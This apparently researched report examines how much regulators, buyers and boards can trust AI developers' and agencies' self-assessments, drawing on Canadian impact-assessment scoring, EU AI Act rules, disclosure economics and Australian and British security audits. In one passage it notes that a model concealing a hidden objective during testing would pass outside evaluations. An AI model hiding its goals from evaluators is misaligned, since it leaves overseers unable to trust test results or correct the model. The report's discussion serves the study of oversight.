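# How reliable are AI developers' assessments of their own risks and controls?

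## What AI self-assessments ask and what decisions rest on them

An AI self-assessment is a judgment that an organisation makes about its own AI systems, risks or safeguards, for someone else to rely on. Companies and public bodies write them for regulators, customers, insurers and the general public. They range from one-page checklists to reports of hundreds of pages that deal with questions such as whether a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. If a named officer signs a statement that the assessment is true, that statement is called an attestation.

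People who receive a self-assessment usually have a decision to make. A procurement officer has to choose a supplier, a licensing authority has to decide whether to allow a product onto the market, an insurer has to set a premium, and a company's board has to approve or delay a release. Few of these people have seen the system's code, its training data or the developer's internal test results, so they have to decide how much to rely on the developer's answers.

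AI self-assessments differ in what the organisation has to judge about itself and in what follows from that judgment. Both depend partly on the type of document. Four types are common: the maturity framework, the self-classification, the public safety document and the scored questionnaire.

### The main types of self-assessment

A maturity framework is a list of safeguards with a scale beside each one. Practitioners call a specific safeguard a control, such as access restrictions on a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a test required before release. The steps on the scale, called maturity levels, typically run from "ad hoc", where staff do the work when someone remembers, to "embedded", where it is routine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a widely used list, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It groups AI risk management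 under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but has no scale. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, adds one. An evaluator, who may work for the organisation itself, scores statements drawn from the framework on a scale of 1 to 5, based on how much of the activity the organisation covers, how robustly it does the work and how wide a range of people contribute. The score creates no legal duty, but it matters when a buyer writes a minimum level into a contract or a board uses the results to decide where to spend.

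Self-classification has much more direct legal effects. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a list of sensitive uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring and education, and systems for these uses normally count as high-risk and carry heavy duties. Article 6(3) is the way out. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may conclude that its system is not high-risk after all, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

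- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk. A program that sorts incoming job applications by department might qualify for the exception, but one that profiles and ranks the applicants could not. The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and give it to a national authority on request, but no authority has to approve the reasoning first.

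Providers of high-risk systems then go through a conformity assessment, which for most of the listed uses they carry out themselves under Annex VI, the "internal control" procedure. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then attests to conformity by signing a declaration of conformity, and attaches the CE mark. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed one. None of this is compulsory yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus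 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

Developers choose which questions to answer in their published safety documents, which have no set form or fixed recipient. In a model card, a developer describes a model's uses, limits, training and test results. A system card is the longer safety report that a leading AI company publishes with a major model. In a frontier safety framework, a company sets its own rules for which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The largest decision that rests on these documents is whether to release the model, and the developer usually makes it.

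The scored questionnaire is the easiest type to follow from start to finish, because the arithmetic is public.

### From an answer to a duty: the Canadian questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about the people they serve. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level 1 (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level 2, 51% to 75% is Level 3, and anything higher is Level 4.

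A system's level determines which duties apply to it. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system needs the approval of the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a Level 4 system needs the approval of the Treasury Board. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

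Departments have to publish their completed forms. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning model that sorts employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the claims where nothing would change. Using personal information, combining several data sources and connecting to other IT systems each added 4 points, and "partial automation" added 2. The department rated the effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances as "little to no impact", and each of those answers added 1. The total was 30, and the mitigation score was 29, too low for the deduction.

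The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose question counts match that version, gives a maximum raw score of 126. The system's 30 points were 23.8% of that maximum, which put it in Level 1.

The department answered "No", for 0 points, when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for another project shows that a "Yes" is worth 3 points. Three more points would have brought the total to 33, or 26.2%, which is Level 2. The duties would have changed as follows.

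| Duty | 30 points: Level 1 | 33 points: Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one qualified expert reviews the system and the department publishes the review or a summary, or it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice through every service channel |
| Explanation | A general description, published | Also an explanation to each client with any decision that denies a benefit or service |
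| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| Human involvement in each decision | Not required | Not required |

The same branch of the department had answered "Yes" before. Its earlier form, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covered a one-off model that sorted old claims into the same three categories. That system scored 27 points, which put it at Level 2, with peer review and public notice. The two forms are not directly comparable, because the earlier one used version 0.9.1, which had fewer questions, and some other answers differ: the earlier model replaced a human decision, while the department described the later one as supporting an officer. Neither form gives a reason for the change from "Yes" to "No", and there may have been a good one. Still,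 much depended on a question that reasonable people could answer either way for an unemployment benefit.

The question about vulnerable clients is similarly open to interpretation. Employment and Social Development Canada answered that people claiming employment insurance are not "particularly vulnerable". Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "Yes" for its own project, an assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay cases, which added 3 points to its score. A "Yes" here would also have raised the insurance model to Level 2.

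Mitigation answers can also move a system across a boundary. Under the current scoring, a system with 49 risk points has 29% of the maximum, which puts it at Level 2. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, just short of the 80% mark, the system stays at Level 2. One more point triggers the deduction, which lowers the score to 24.6% and moves the system to Level 1. In version 0.10.0, a department could earn a point by answering "Yes" when asked whether it had built security and privacy into the system from the concept stage.

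A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is incautious for risk questions, because a department that has not found out whether a risk exists gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

A peer reviewer from outside the project may catch a wrong answer, but only at Level 2 and above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by checking the answers against the available information and confirming the level, and to continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancies. Level 1 systems get no peer review, so when a department's answers place a system at Level 1, no peer reviewer checks those answers. The form is still published, and departments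 should have documents ready if someone requests them, but the form shows the public only the answers and the department's own explanations.

Readers also need the version number to interpret such a score, because the scoring has changed. A score of 30 was Level 1 under one version, while a score of 27 was Level 2 under another, and the maximum has since risen from 126 to 169. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that the officials who maintain the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

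### How common self-assessment is in AI rules

Canada's questionnaire is unusual in how much of its working is visible, but its reliance on the assessed organisation's own answers is common. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) give the best count in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which has a company at the frontier of AI development, and found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or checking claims about it. Self-assessment is one way of meeting 90 of these provisions, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions offer a choice, and the 46 that don't list self-assessment don't necessarily require an outside check.

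A provision counted only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what. An instruction to audit once a year, without specifying what to examine, did not qualify. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document, so long guidelines produce many records. Australia accounts for 25 of the 136, 13 of them from the state of New South Wales. The figures therefore describe how often drafters write self-assessment into their texts, not how many AI systems undergo self-assessment or whether anybody complies.

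The numbers have four further limits. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. They excluded companies' voluntary commitments, including frontier safety frameworks, and their data end on 30 July 2026.

Within those limits, the study gives a fairly clear idea of what a self-assessment is likely to look like. It may well come from a company that uses an AI system it did not build, since 43 of the provisions apply to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and 40 to providers. It will often report a test without a pass mark, because most of the provisions name a type of test but don't specify the threshold, the benchmark or what counts as failure. The independent checks that Schwab and colleagues did find tended to come from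 older regimes. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates extends ordinary supplier management to AI by expecting licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to carry out an evaluation. Companies face somewhat more pressure than these counts suggest. Japan's government requires firms that want to sell it generative AI to complete check sheets, with a verification step before release and another after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

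### Why regulators rely on it

One practical reason for self-assessment is that outside review takes time and money. The Canadian guide to peer review suggests that departments allow one to three months for a review. Reviewers need a security clearance and about five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and work, and the department may have to pay them. This is reasonable for a system that decides who receives a benefit, but it would be prohibitive for every minor tool in a government. A questionnaire lets officials reserve reviewers for the systems where the stakes seem highest. The weakness, as the insurance example shows, is that the department's own answers determine which systems those are.

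Outside checks also need a body with the authority to carry them out and act on the results, and few governments have created one. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can compel action based on its findings. Politics also affects whether governments adopt such checks. California's SB-1047 would have introduced third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, the state then passed SB-53, which relies on developer disclosure and incident reports, and industry welcomed its flexibility.

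Another argument is that answering the questions teaches the people who do it. The Treasury Board Secretariat presents the Canadian questionnaire as a way for departments to understand their risks, and it wants a team from several disciplines to complete it at the start of the design phase, when changes are still easy to make, and again before launch. This is plausible, because a team that has to state how long the effects of a wrong decision will last may think about it for the first time. But it only works if the team engages with the question. In the insurance form that scored 30 points, the department answered six different questions with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. One of the questions was why the effects on people's equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would be small. The department also said there were no trade-offs between clients'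 interests and the programme's objectives.

The strongest reason to rely on a developer's self-assessment is that the developer knows the most about its model. It has the training data, the model's internal workings, the failed tests and the engineers who remember why a safeguard was delayed. Seth and Sankarapu argue that outside evaluators can usually do little more than send a model inputs and study its outputs, under access agreements that companies enter voluntarily. They compared the evidence that AI laws and guidelines presume with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. For each of the seven instruments they examined most closely, that access was insufficient for at least one claim. Their ratings involve judgment, and they accept that outside tests work well for many purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a certain capability. Outside tests are less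 able to support claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. The developer can also look inside the model, but Seth and Sankarapu do not think the methods for doing so are mature enough to settle the matter either. A confident self-assessment on such a question may therefore go beyond what anyone knows, including the developer.

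## What makes an answer informative, and the two ways it goes wrong

A "yes" on a questionnaire is useful only if developers who have the control give that answer more often than developers who don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. It is the share of developers with the control who say "yes", divided by the share of developers without it who say "yes". At a ratio of 1, the two groups say "yes" equally often and the reader learns nothing from the answer. The further the ratio is above 1, the more a "yes" should raise the reader's confidence that the developer has the control.

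In an invented example, a buyer asks 1,000 developers whether they restrict access to their model weights. Of the 400 that do, 98% say "yes", but so do 70% of the 600 that don't. The buyer receives 812 yeses, of which 392 are true, so a "yes" raises the buyer's belief that a developer has the control from 40% to only about 48%. The likelihood ratio is 98 divided by 70, or 1.4.

The buyer then requires evidence, such as an access log, with every "yes", and the share of developers without the control who say "yes" falls from 70% to 15%. The likelihood ratio rises to about 6.5.

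| | Answer alone | Answer with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True yeses | 392 | 392 |
| False yeses | 420 | 90 |
| Belief that a developer has the control, after a "yes" | 48% | 81% |
| Belief that a developer has the control, after a "no" | 4% | 2% |

The same method works for any starting belief. Multiplying the odds before the answer by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A belief of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. A likelihood ratio of 1.4 raises the odds to 0.93, which is a belief of 48%. A ratio of 6.5 raises them to about 4.4, which is a belief of 81%.

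The drawback of requiring evidence is that some developers have the control but cannot document it. If only 80% of the developers with the control could still answer "yes", a "yes" would raise the buyer's belief that the control exists to 78%, nearly as high as if all of them could. A "no" would become less reliable, since 14% of the developers who gave it would have the control.

In this example, a "no" is very informative even without evidence. Few developers would deny having a safeguard they have, so buyers can believe most admitted gaps and spend their time checking the "yes" answers.

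Checking a set of answers, for example by auditing security scores, gives an overstatement rate, which is the share of checked answers that claimed more than the evidence supported. If the buyer checked all 812 unsupported yeses, the rate would be 52%. This rate depends on both how carefully developers answer and how common the control is. If 800 of the 1,000 developers had the control and everyone answered as before, only 140 of 924 yeses would be false, a rate of 15%. The likelihood ratio would still be 1.4, and a "yes" would raise the buyer's belief only from 80% to 85%. The overstatement rate can therefore be low because most developers have the control, even if their answers are not very informative.

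Adding questions to a form provides less evidence than it would if the answers were independent. Ten independent answers with a ratio of 1.4 each would have a combined ratio of about 29, which is strong evidence. But the same people write all the answers on a form, with the same habits and the same interest in the outcome. Someone who gives the company the benefit of the doubt on the first question will probably do so on the tenth.

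False yeses can come from honest error or from strategic reporting. Clearer questions help people who are trying to answer correctly, while penalties deter people from giving answers they know are wrong. Penalties affect sincere respondents only by giving them a reason to check their answers.

### Honest error

Optimism bias is sincere overestimation of one's own performance. Psychologists study how well people judge themselves by comparing self-ratings with test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) on subjects from schoolwork and sport to medical skills. The average correlation between self-rating and measured performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that self-ratings track performance perfectly. If both measures follow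 a bell curve, the person with the higher self-rating in a pair is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation varied widely by skill: it was 0.63 for language skills but only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's expression whether they are lying. Zell and Krizan attribute the gap to feedback and to how clearly people can define the skill. Language learners get constant correction, while people seldom find out whether someone they took to be honest was lying. Self-ratings were also more accurate for specific abilities than for general ability (0.28 against 0.18), and for simple tasks than for highly complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). These comparisons are less secure than the overall average, because the one on complexity rests on two meta-analyses and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

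A correlation also cannot show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect. Zell and Krizan cite other research suggesting that overrating is more common than underrating, but their own figures show only that self-ratings are a weak guide to performance.

The figure of 0.29 does not apply to organisations, because it describes individuals who rated their own abilities. An organisation can often look up the answer in its access logs and test records, and its employees can correct one another. Self-insight hardly matters, for example, when the question is whether every account with access to the model weights requires a hardware key.

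Individuals, however, judge themselves poorly when the task is complex, the standard is partly subjective and feedback is rare. Many questions about AI safeguards meet these conditions, such as how well a company's security would hold up against a determined attacker, which people inside the company have to judge. A company that has never detected an attempt to steal its model may have good security, may have had no attackers, or may have missed them. Zell and Krizan also point to earlier research in which the people with the least skill in a field were the worst at judging their own level. A company without a security specialist could well have the same problem, although the synthesis has no data on organisations and cannot show whether colleagues correct each other's optimism or reinforce it.

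Vague scales make honest error more likely. People rating their own athletic ability, for example, may be thinking of the sports they are good at. A maturity scale can also be read in different ways. A company might test its main models thoroughly before release but not test minor updates. Its staff, thinking of the main models, might rate pre-release testing as "embedded", while an auditor thinking of the updates would choose a much lower level. Both ratings would be honest, but a buyer still could not compare the company's score with a competitor's, since the competitor may have read the scale differently.

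Some respondents do not know the answer. A compliance officer may know that company policy is to remove contractors' access on the day they leave, but only the system administrators know whether this happens. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the officer will probably answer "yes" because of the policy. The Canadian rule that an unknown risk gets the lowest score also hides this kind of ignorance from readers.

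### Strategic reporting when nobody can check the answer

Strategic reporting means choosing what to report, or how to report it, because of the consequences the answer will have. It includes lying, but a company can also mislead without lying by leaving out unfavourable facts. Economists have studied both, starting with the case in which the reader cannot check a statement.

A statement is "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by making it and the receiver cannot verify it. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both of them. Their interests overlap but are not identical. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender never reveals the exact information and at most conveys a rough category.

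In a standard version of the model, a supplier knows its true security score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, while the supplier wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact scores are useless here because every supplier would add 10 points, the buyer would learn to subtract 10, and suppliers would then add 20.

Two broad categories do work. If suppliers say "low" when their score is below 30 and "high" otherwise, the buyer will estimate 15 for the low group and 65 for the high group, the midpoint of each. A supplier with a true score of 25 would like the buyer to estimate 35. Since 15 is 20 points away from that and 65 is 30 points away, the supplier does best by truthfully saying "low". If suppliers wanted to look only 5 points better than they are, three categories could work. If they wanted to look 25 or more points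 better, no message would be believable.

Communication therefore becomes more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. This matters for self-assessments because the same form can go to readers with different interests. A board that uses a maturity score to decide where to spend money wants roughly what the staff who fill in the form should want. A bidder for a contract usually wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is. Every bidder then says "high", and the likelihood ratio of an unsupported answer falls to 1.

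In most real settings, a false answer has some downside for the sender, which may be the risk of an audit and a penalty, the work of fabricating figures, or discomfort with lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modeled this situation and found that almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver can work out and correct for the exaggeration of senders with low true values, but senders with high values run out of room at the top of the scale and end up making the same claims. When lying has a larger downside, reports are closer to the truth and fewer senders crowd together at the top.

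If the model is a fair guide, a middling self-rating may be more informative than a top one. The model also implies that readers who expect exaggeration will mark down every answer, so a company that reports its true level will look worse than it is. This puts pressure to exaggerate on companies that would prefer to be accurate. But Kartik's results are mathematical and assume that readers know how strong the temptation to exaggerate is. A procurement officer who underestimates it will not mark answers down enough.

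### Strategic silence

The situation is different if the company has evidence that a reader could verify, such as a result from a recognised test, and can choose only whether to show it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argued that a company with bad results will not protect itself by withholding them.

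Suppose developers' test results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer at first assumes an unpublished result is average, or 50. Every developer with a result above 50 then gains by publishing it. Once they do, the unpublished results average 25, and the buyer lowers the estimate to match. Developers with results above 25 now gain by publishing, which brings the average down again. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain. In Milgrom's model, buyers therefore expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

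This works only under certain conditions. If it always worked, governments would not need to make disclosure compulsory. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers care about quality, know the range on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. When disclosure is expensive, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing.

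*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information even when competitors could not use it. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether managers have any information to share, so they cannot tell a silent manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report.

An example with invented numbers shows how much developers that have not tested help others hide poor results. There are 100 developers, and the true quality of their models is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. A quarter of them have never run the test, for reasons unrelated to how good their models are. Of the 75 that have, the 25 with results below about 33 stay silent and the other 50 publish. Of the 50 silent developers, 25 have not tested and have models that average 50, while 25 are hiding results and have models that average about 17. The buyer can't tell the two groups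 apart, so it estimates each silent developer's model at the combined average of about 33. A developer with a lower result, such as 20, is therefore better off staying silent, and unravelling stops. The developers that never ran the test are worse off, because the buyer estimates their models at 33 when the true average is 50.

If a system card contains no result for a particular test, the developer may not have run it, may have considered the result unreliable, or may have disliked it. One way to remove the ambiguity is to require developers to state whether they ran the test. Requiring them to publish every result works better if they are also required to test, because otherwise it could discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might do fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

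Organisations that sell tests can also benefit when buyers cannot tell whether a seller who shows no result failed the test or never took it. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, modelled a certifier with no competitors that sells tests to sellers who do not yet know their own quality. The certifier earns the most from a test that only some sellers buy, because a seller who gets a bad result can then hide among those who never took the test, which makes the test worth more to the seller. A less precise certificate can therefore leave the market better informed, because the certifier charges less for it and more sellers buy it and show the result. Asseyer and Weksler note that Energy Star, a simple label for energy efficiency, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, while only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which typically uses a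 scale of around 20 steps. That fits their model, but bonds and dishwashers differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

Unravelling also works only if readers are suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender decided whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

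A laboratory game is much simpler than a procurement decision, and professional buyers may be warier than the players were. But buyers rarely get the feedback that would make them warier. An official who approves a supplier despite a blank answer may not find out what the supplier left out for years, if ever.

### Signs that distinguish error from strategy

A single false answer looks the same whether the respondent was mistaken or deliberately misleading. Patterns across many answers are more useful for telling the two apart. Four patterns may point to deliberate misreporting, though some are stronger evidence than others.

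The weakest sign of deliberate misreporting is that all the errors are in one direction. People who guess at random will sometimes understate their safeguards, so one-sided errors suggest something more than ignorance. But optimism bias also produces one-sided errors, and so does a form on which respondents who don't know the answer tend to choose the favourable option. Errors that change direction with the incentive are stronger evidence. Optimism doesn't explain why a company would describe its security as strong when it bids for a contract and as weak when it applies for a grant to improve it.

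Errors that grow with the stakes are somewhat better evidence of insincerity, though honest optimism can produce them too. Zell and Krizan cite research in which people judged themselves less accurately on qualities that mattered to them, apparently because they wanted to think well of themselves. Systems with more at stake also tend to be more complex, which makes honest mistakes more likely. The best comparison keeps the system and the question the same and changes only the consequences. Researchers have come close to this with banks' risk models. If a company gives an unchanged control a 3 in an internal review and a 5 in a bid a month later, sincere belief is a poor explanation for the difference.

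Scores bunched just above a pass mark are harder to explain by optimism. A general tendency to overrate would raise all the scores, not leave a gap just below the mark and a pile just above it. A company that is reporting strategically has a reason to exaggerate only enough to pass, because a larger exaggeration brings no further benefit and may be easier to detect. Bunching could also be innocent, if companies do real work until they reach the mark and then stop. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the organisations just above the mark have the controls they claimed. A single score near a boundary is weak evidence, including the Canadian insurance model's 30 points, which put it just inside Level 1. An analyst would need many forms, scored under the same version of the questionnaire, to see whether scores cluster there.

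The strongest sign is a company's failure to correct an answer after receiving evidence that it is wrong. This is not conclusive, because the evidence may have reached an engineer but not the officer who signed the form. People can also be slow to learn from experience. In Zell and Krizan's synthesis, self-ratings after a test were hardly more accurate than those before it, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.27. But a written audit finding that a specific control is missing is much harder to overlook than a vague impression of having done badly on a test. If the reader sends the finding to the person who signed, sets a date for a correction and invites the company to explain any disagreement, an honest company can easily respond. A company that neither corrects the answer nor disputes the finding can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know.

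## How often security self-assessments failed when someone checked

Cybersecurity provides the closest evidence on how accurately organisations rate their own safeguards. Governments have long asked departments and contractors to score themselves against lists of controls, and auditors have sometimes compared the scores with documents and system settings. The lists resemble AI maturity frameworks, and AI developers need some of the same controls, such as limits on who has administrator rights. Auditors usually found that organisations had overstated their scores to some extent, and occasionally by an enormous amount. But they checked few organisations and rarely chose them at random.

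### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales introduced a cyber security policy in 2019. Each agency had to rate itself every year from 1 to 5 on 20 mandatory requirements. Level 3 meant that staff met the requirement regularly and consistently and the agency had documented how. Agencies also rated themselves on the Essential Eight, a list of basic defences from the Australian Cyber Security Centre that includes prompt software updates, backups and multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity at login).

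In 2021 the Audit Office of New South Wales published *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*, which checked nine agencies' self-ratings for the year to June 2020. The auditors interviewed the staff who ran the controls, read plans and risk registers, and examined technical settings. They chose important agencies rather than a random sample. The nine included health, education, transport and the treasury, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*.

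All nine agencies had overstated their maturity on at least one of the 20 requirements, and seven could not produce evidence for their Essential Eight ratings. Two had reported an approved cyber security plan that did not exist, according to FST Media. The missing plans are the hardest of these errors to explain by a vague scale, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an agency manages access at level 2 or level 3 but should be able to agree on whether it has an approved plan. The two agencies could still have made an honest mistake, for instance if someone counted a draft.

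All nine agencies overstated at least one of their 20 ratings, but this could have happened even if only about 10% of ratings were too high. If each rating independently had a 10% chance of being too high, an agency would have an 88% chance of at least one overstatement, and the chance that all nine had one would be 31%. At a rate of 5%, that last chance falls to about 2%. Errors probably cluster in particular agencies when one team fills in the whole form, and if they do, the true rate is likely to be higher than this calculation suggests.

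The agencies reported many weaknesses in their own security. Across the state, only five of 104 rated themselves at level 3 or above on every requirement. All nine audited agencies fell short of even level 1 on at least three of the Essential Eight. These agencies admitted some gaps but still overstated other controls, so their admissions are not a reason to trust the favourable answers on the same form.

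Agencies also had to sign an attestation each year. Seven of the nine kept the template's standard wording, which stated that the agency had managed its risks in line with the mandatory requirements, although this did not match their situation. If officials can sign the template without editing it, agencies with and without the controls will return the same text, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 and the attestation will provide little evidence that the controls are in place.

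Cyber Security NSW, the office that collects the ratings, had the authority to audit them from 2020–21 but had not audited any by February 2023, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber Security NSW* (2023). The ratings were the state's only measure of how mature its agencies' security was. Agencies told the auditors that they did not want Cyber Security NSW to become a strong regulator, but one senior official thought agencies would be more likely to comply if "someone might be looking over their shoulder".

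Independent checks were still uncommon a year later. According to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025), 59% of reporting agencies stated in their 2024 returns that they had no independent assurance. Many agencies had also begun to report jointly. The office received 66 reports covering 177 agencies, down from 110 reports the year before, and a joint report can hide a weak agency among stronger ones. The auditors found some likely errors just by reading the returns. For 12 risks, agencies described their safeguards as "substantially effective" but gave the risk the same rating with the safeguards as without them. Anyone who receives a self-assessment can look for such contradictions without access to the systems.

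The rules became stricter in July 2026. Under Cyber Security NSW's *NSW Cyber Security Policy 2026–2027* (2026), each agency must keep documented evidence for every requirement, provide it on request, and correct any mismatch between its report and what is in place. The agency head must approve, with reasons, any failure to fully meet a requirement. This should make it harder to sign a template unread. But the agency's own internal auditors do the routine checking, and the policy only recommends that they review the attestation before the agency submits it.

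### Australian federal agencies

Australia's federal government used a similar system. It required agencies to implement the "Top Four" of the Essential Eight and to rate their maturity as "ad hoc", "developing", "managing" or "embedded". In *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021), the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) compared selected agencies' answers for 2018–19 with their actual controls.

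Three of the nine audited agencies had claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the Top Four controls. Two were wrong about a control. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not fully restricted administrator privileges, and the Attorney-General's Department had not fully kept its operating systems up to date. The third, which manages the government's investment fund, had made two such claims, both accurate.

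The Attorney-General's Department also ran the self-assessment system, so knowing the rules well did not prevent the error. The rules may have contributed, because the government had one maturity scale for its security policy and another for the technical controls. The ANAO asked the department to clarify how the levels on the two scales corresponded. It also asked for clearer guidance on the level that the reporting portal suggested to agencies. Busy officials may well accept whatever level the portal suggests.

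None of the three agencies responsible for federal cyber security policy and operations had a process for verifying the answers. The ANAO recommended that the Attorney-General's Department obtain some assurance that the answers were accurate, and the department agreed "in principle".

Two later federal reviews looked for evidence behind agencies' claims to be at the "managing" level. Auditors found it for only one of five claims in one review and for both claims in the other. The parliamentary Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit described a "persistent optimism bias" in agencies' self-assessments.

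The audits covered too few agencies to give a rate. Even if the ANAO had chosen the three agencies in its 2021 audit at random, two wrong out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The audits also don't establish that optimism caused the errors, although that is a reasonable guess. Because the government did not publish individual agencies' levels and no contract depended on them, an agency had less to gain from a false answer than a company bidding for work, though its managers may still have wanted to look competent to ministers.

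### Britain's move to independent review

Britain's central government relied on departments' assessments of their own security until April 2023, when it introduced a scheme called GovAssure. Each department still starts by assessing its critical systems, using a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, but an independent reviewer then checks the assessment.

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, described the early results in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Independent reviewers had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, with several fundamental controls at low maturity across departments. The reviews gave the government a more detailed and less reassuring picture than it had before. They do not show how often the old self-assessments overstated security, because the two schemes used different standards.

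GovAssure could eventually provide better evidence than the Australian audits because it pairs a department's own assessment with a reviewer's findings for the same system, under the same framework and at about the same time. With enough of these pairs, the government could work out which controls departments overrate most and by how much, then write clearer questions about those controls or have reviewers check them first.

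### How US defence contractors score themselves

US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must implement 110 security controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard, SP 800-171. They also report a score to the Defense Department. Under the department's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses points for each missing control: 5 if its absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of sensitive information, 3 if the effect on security would be specific and confined, and 1 otherwise. The possible deductions add up to 313, so scores run from 110 down to −203.

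The scale can mislead a reader who is used to percentages. A company with 88 of the 110 controls in place scores 88 if the missing 22 are worth one point each, but 0 if they are worth five points each. The weighting is sensible because some missing controls are much more dangerous than others, but it means that one serious misunderstanding can change the score a lot.

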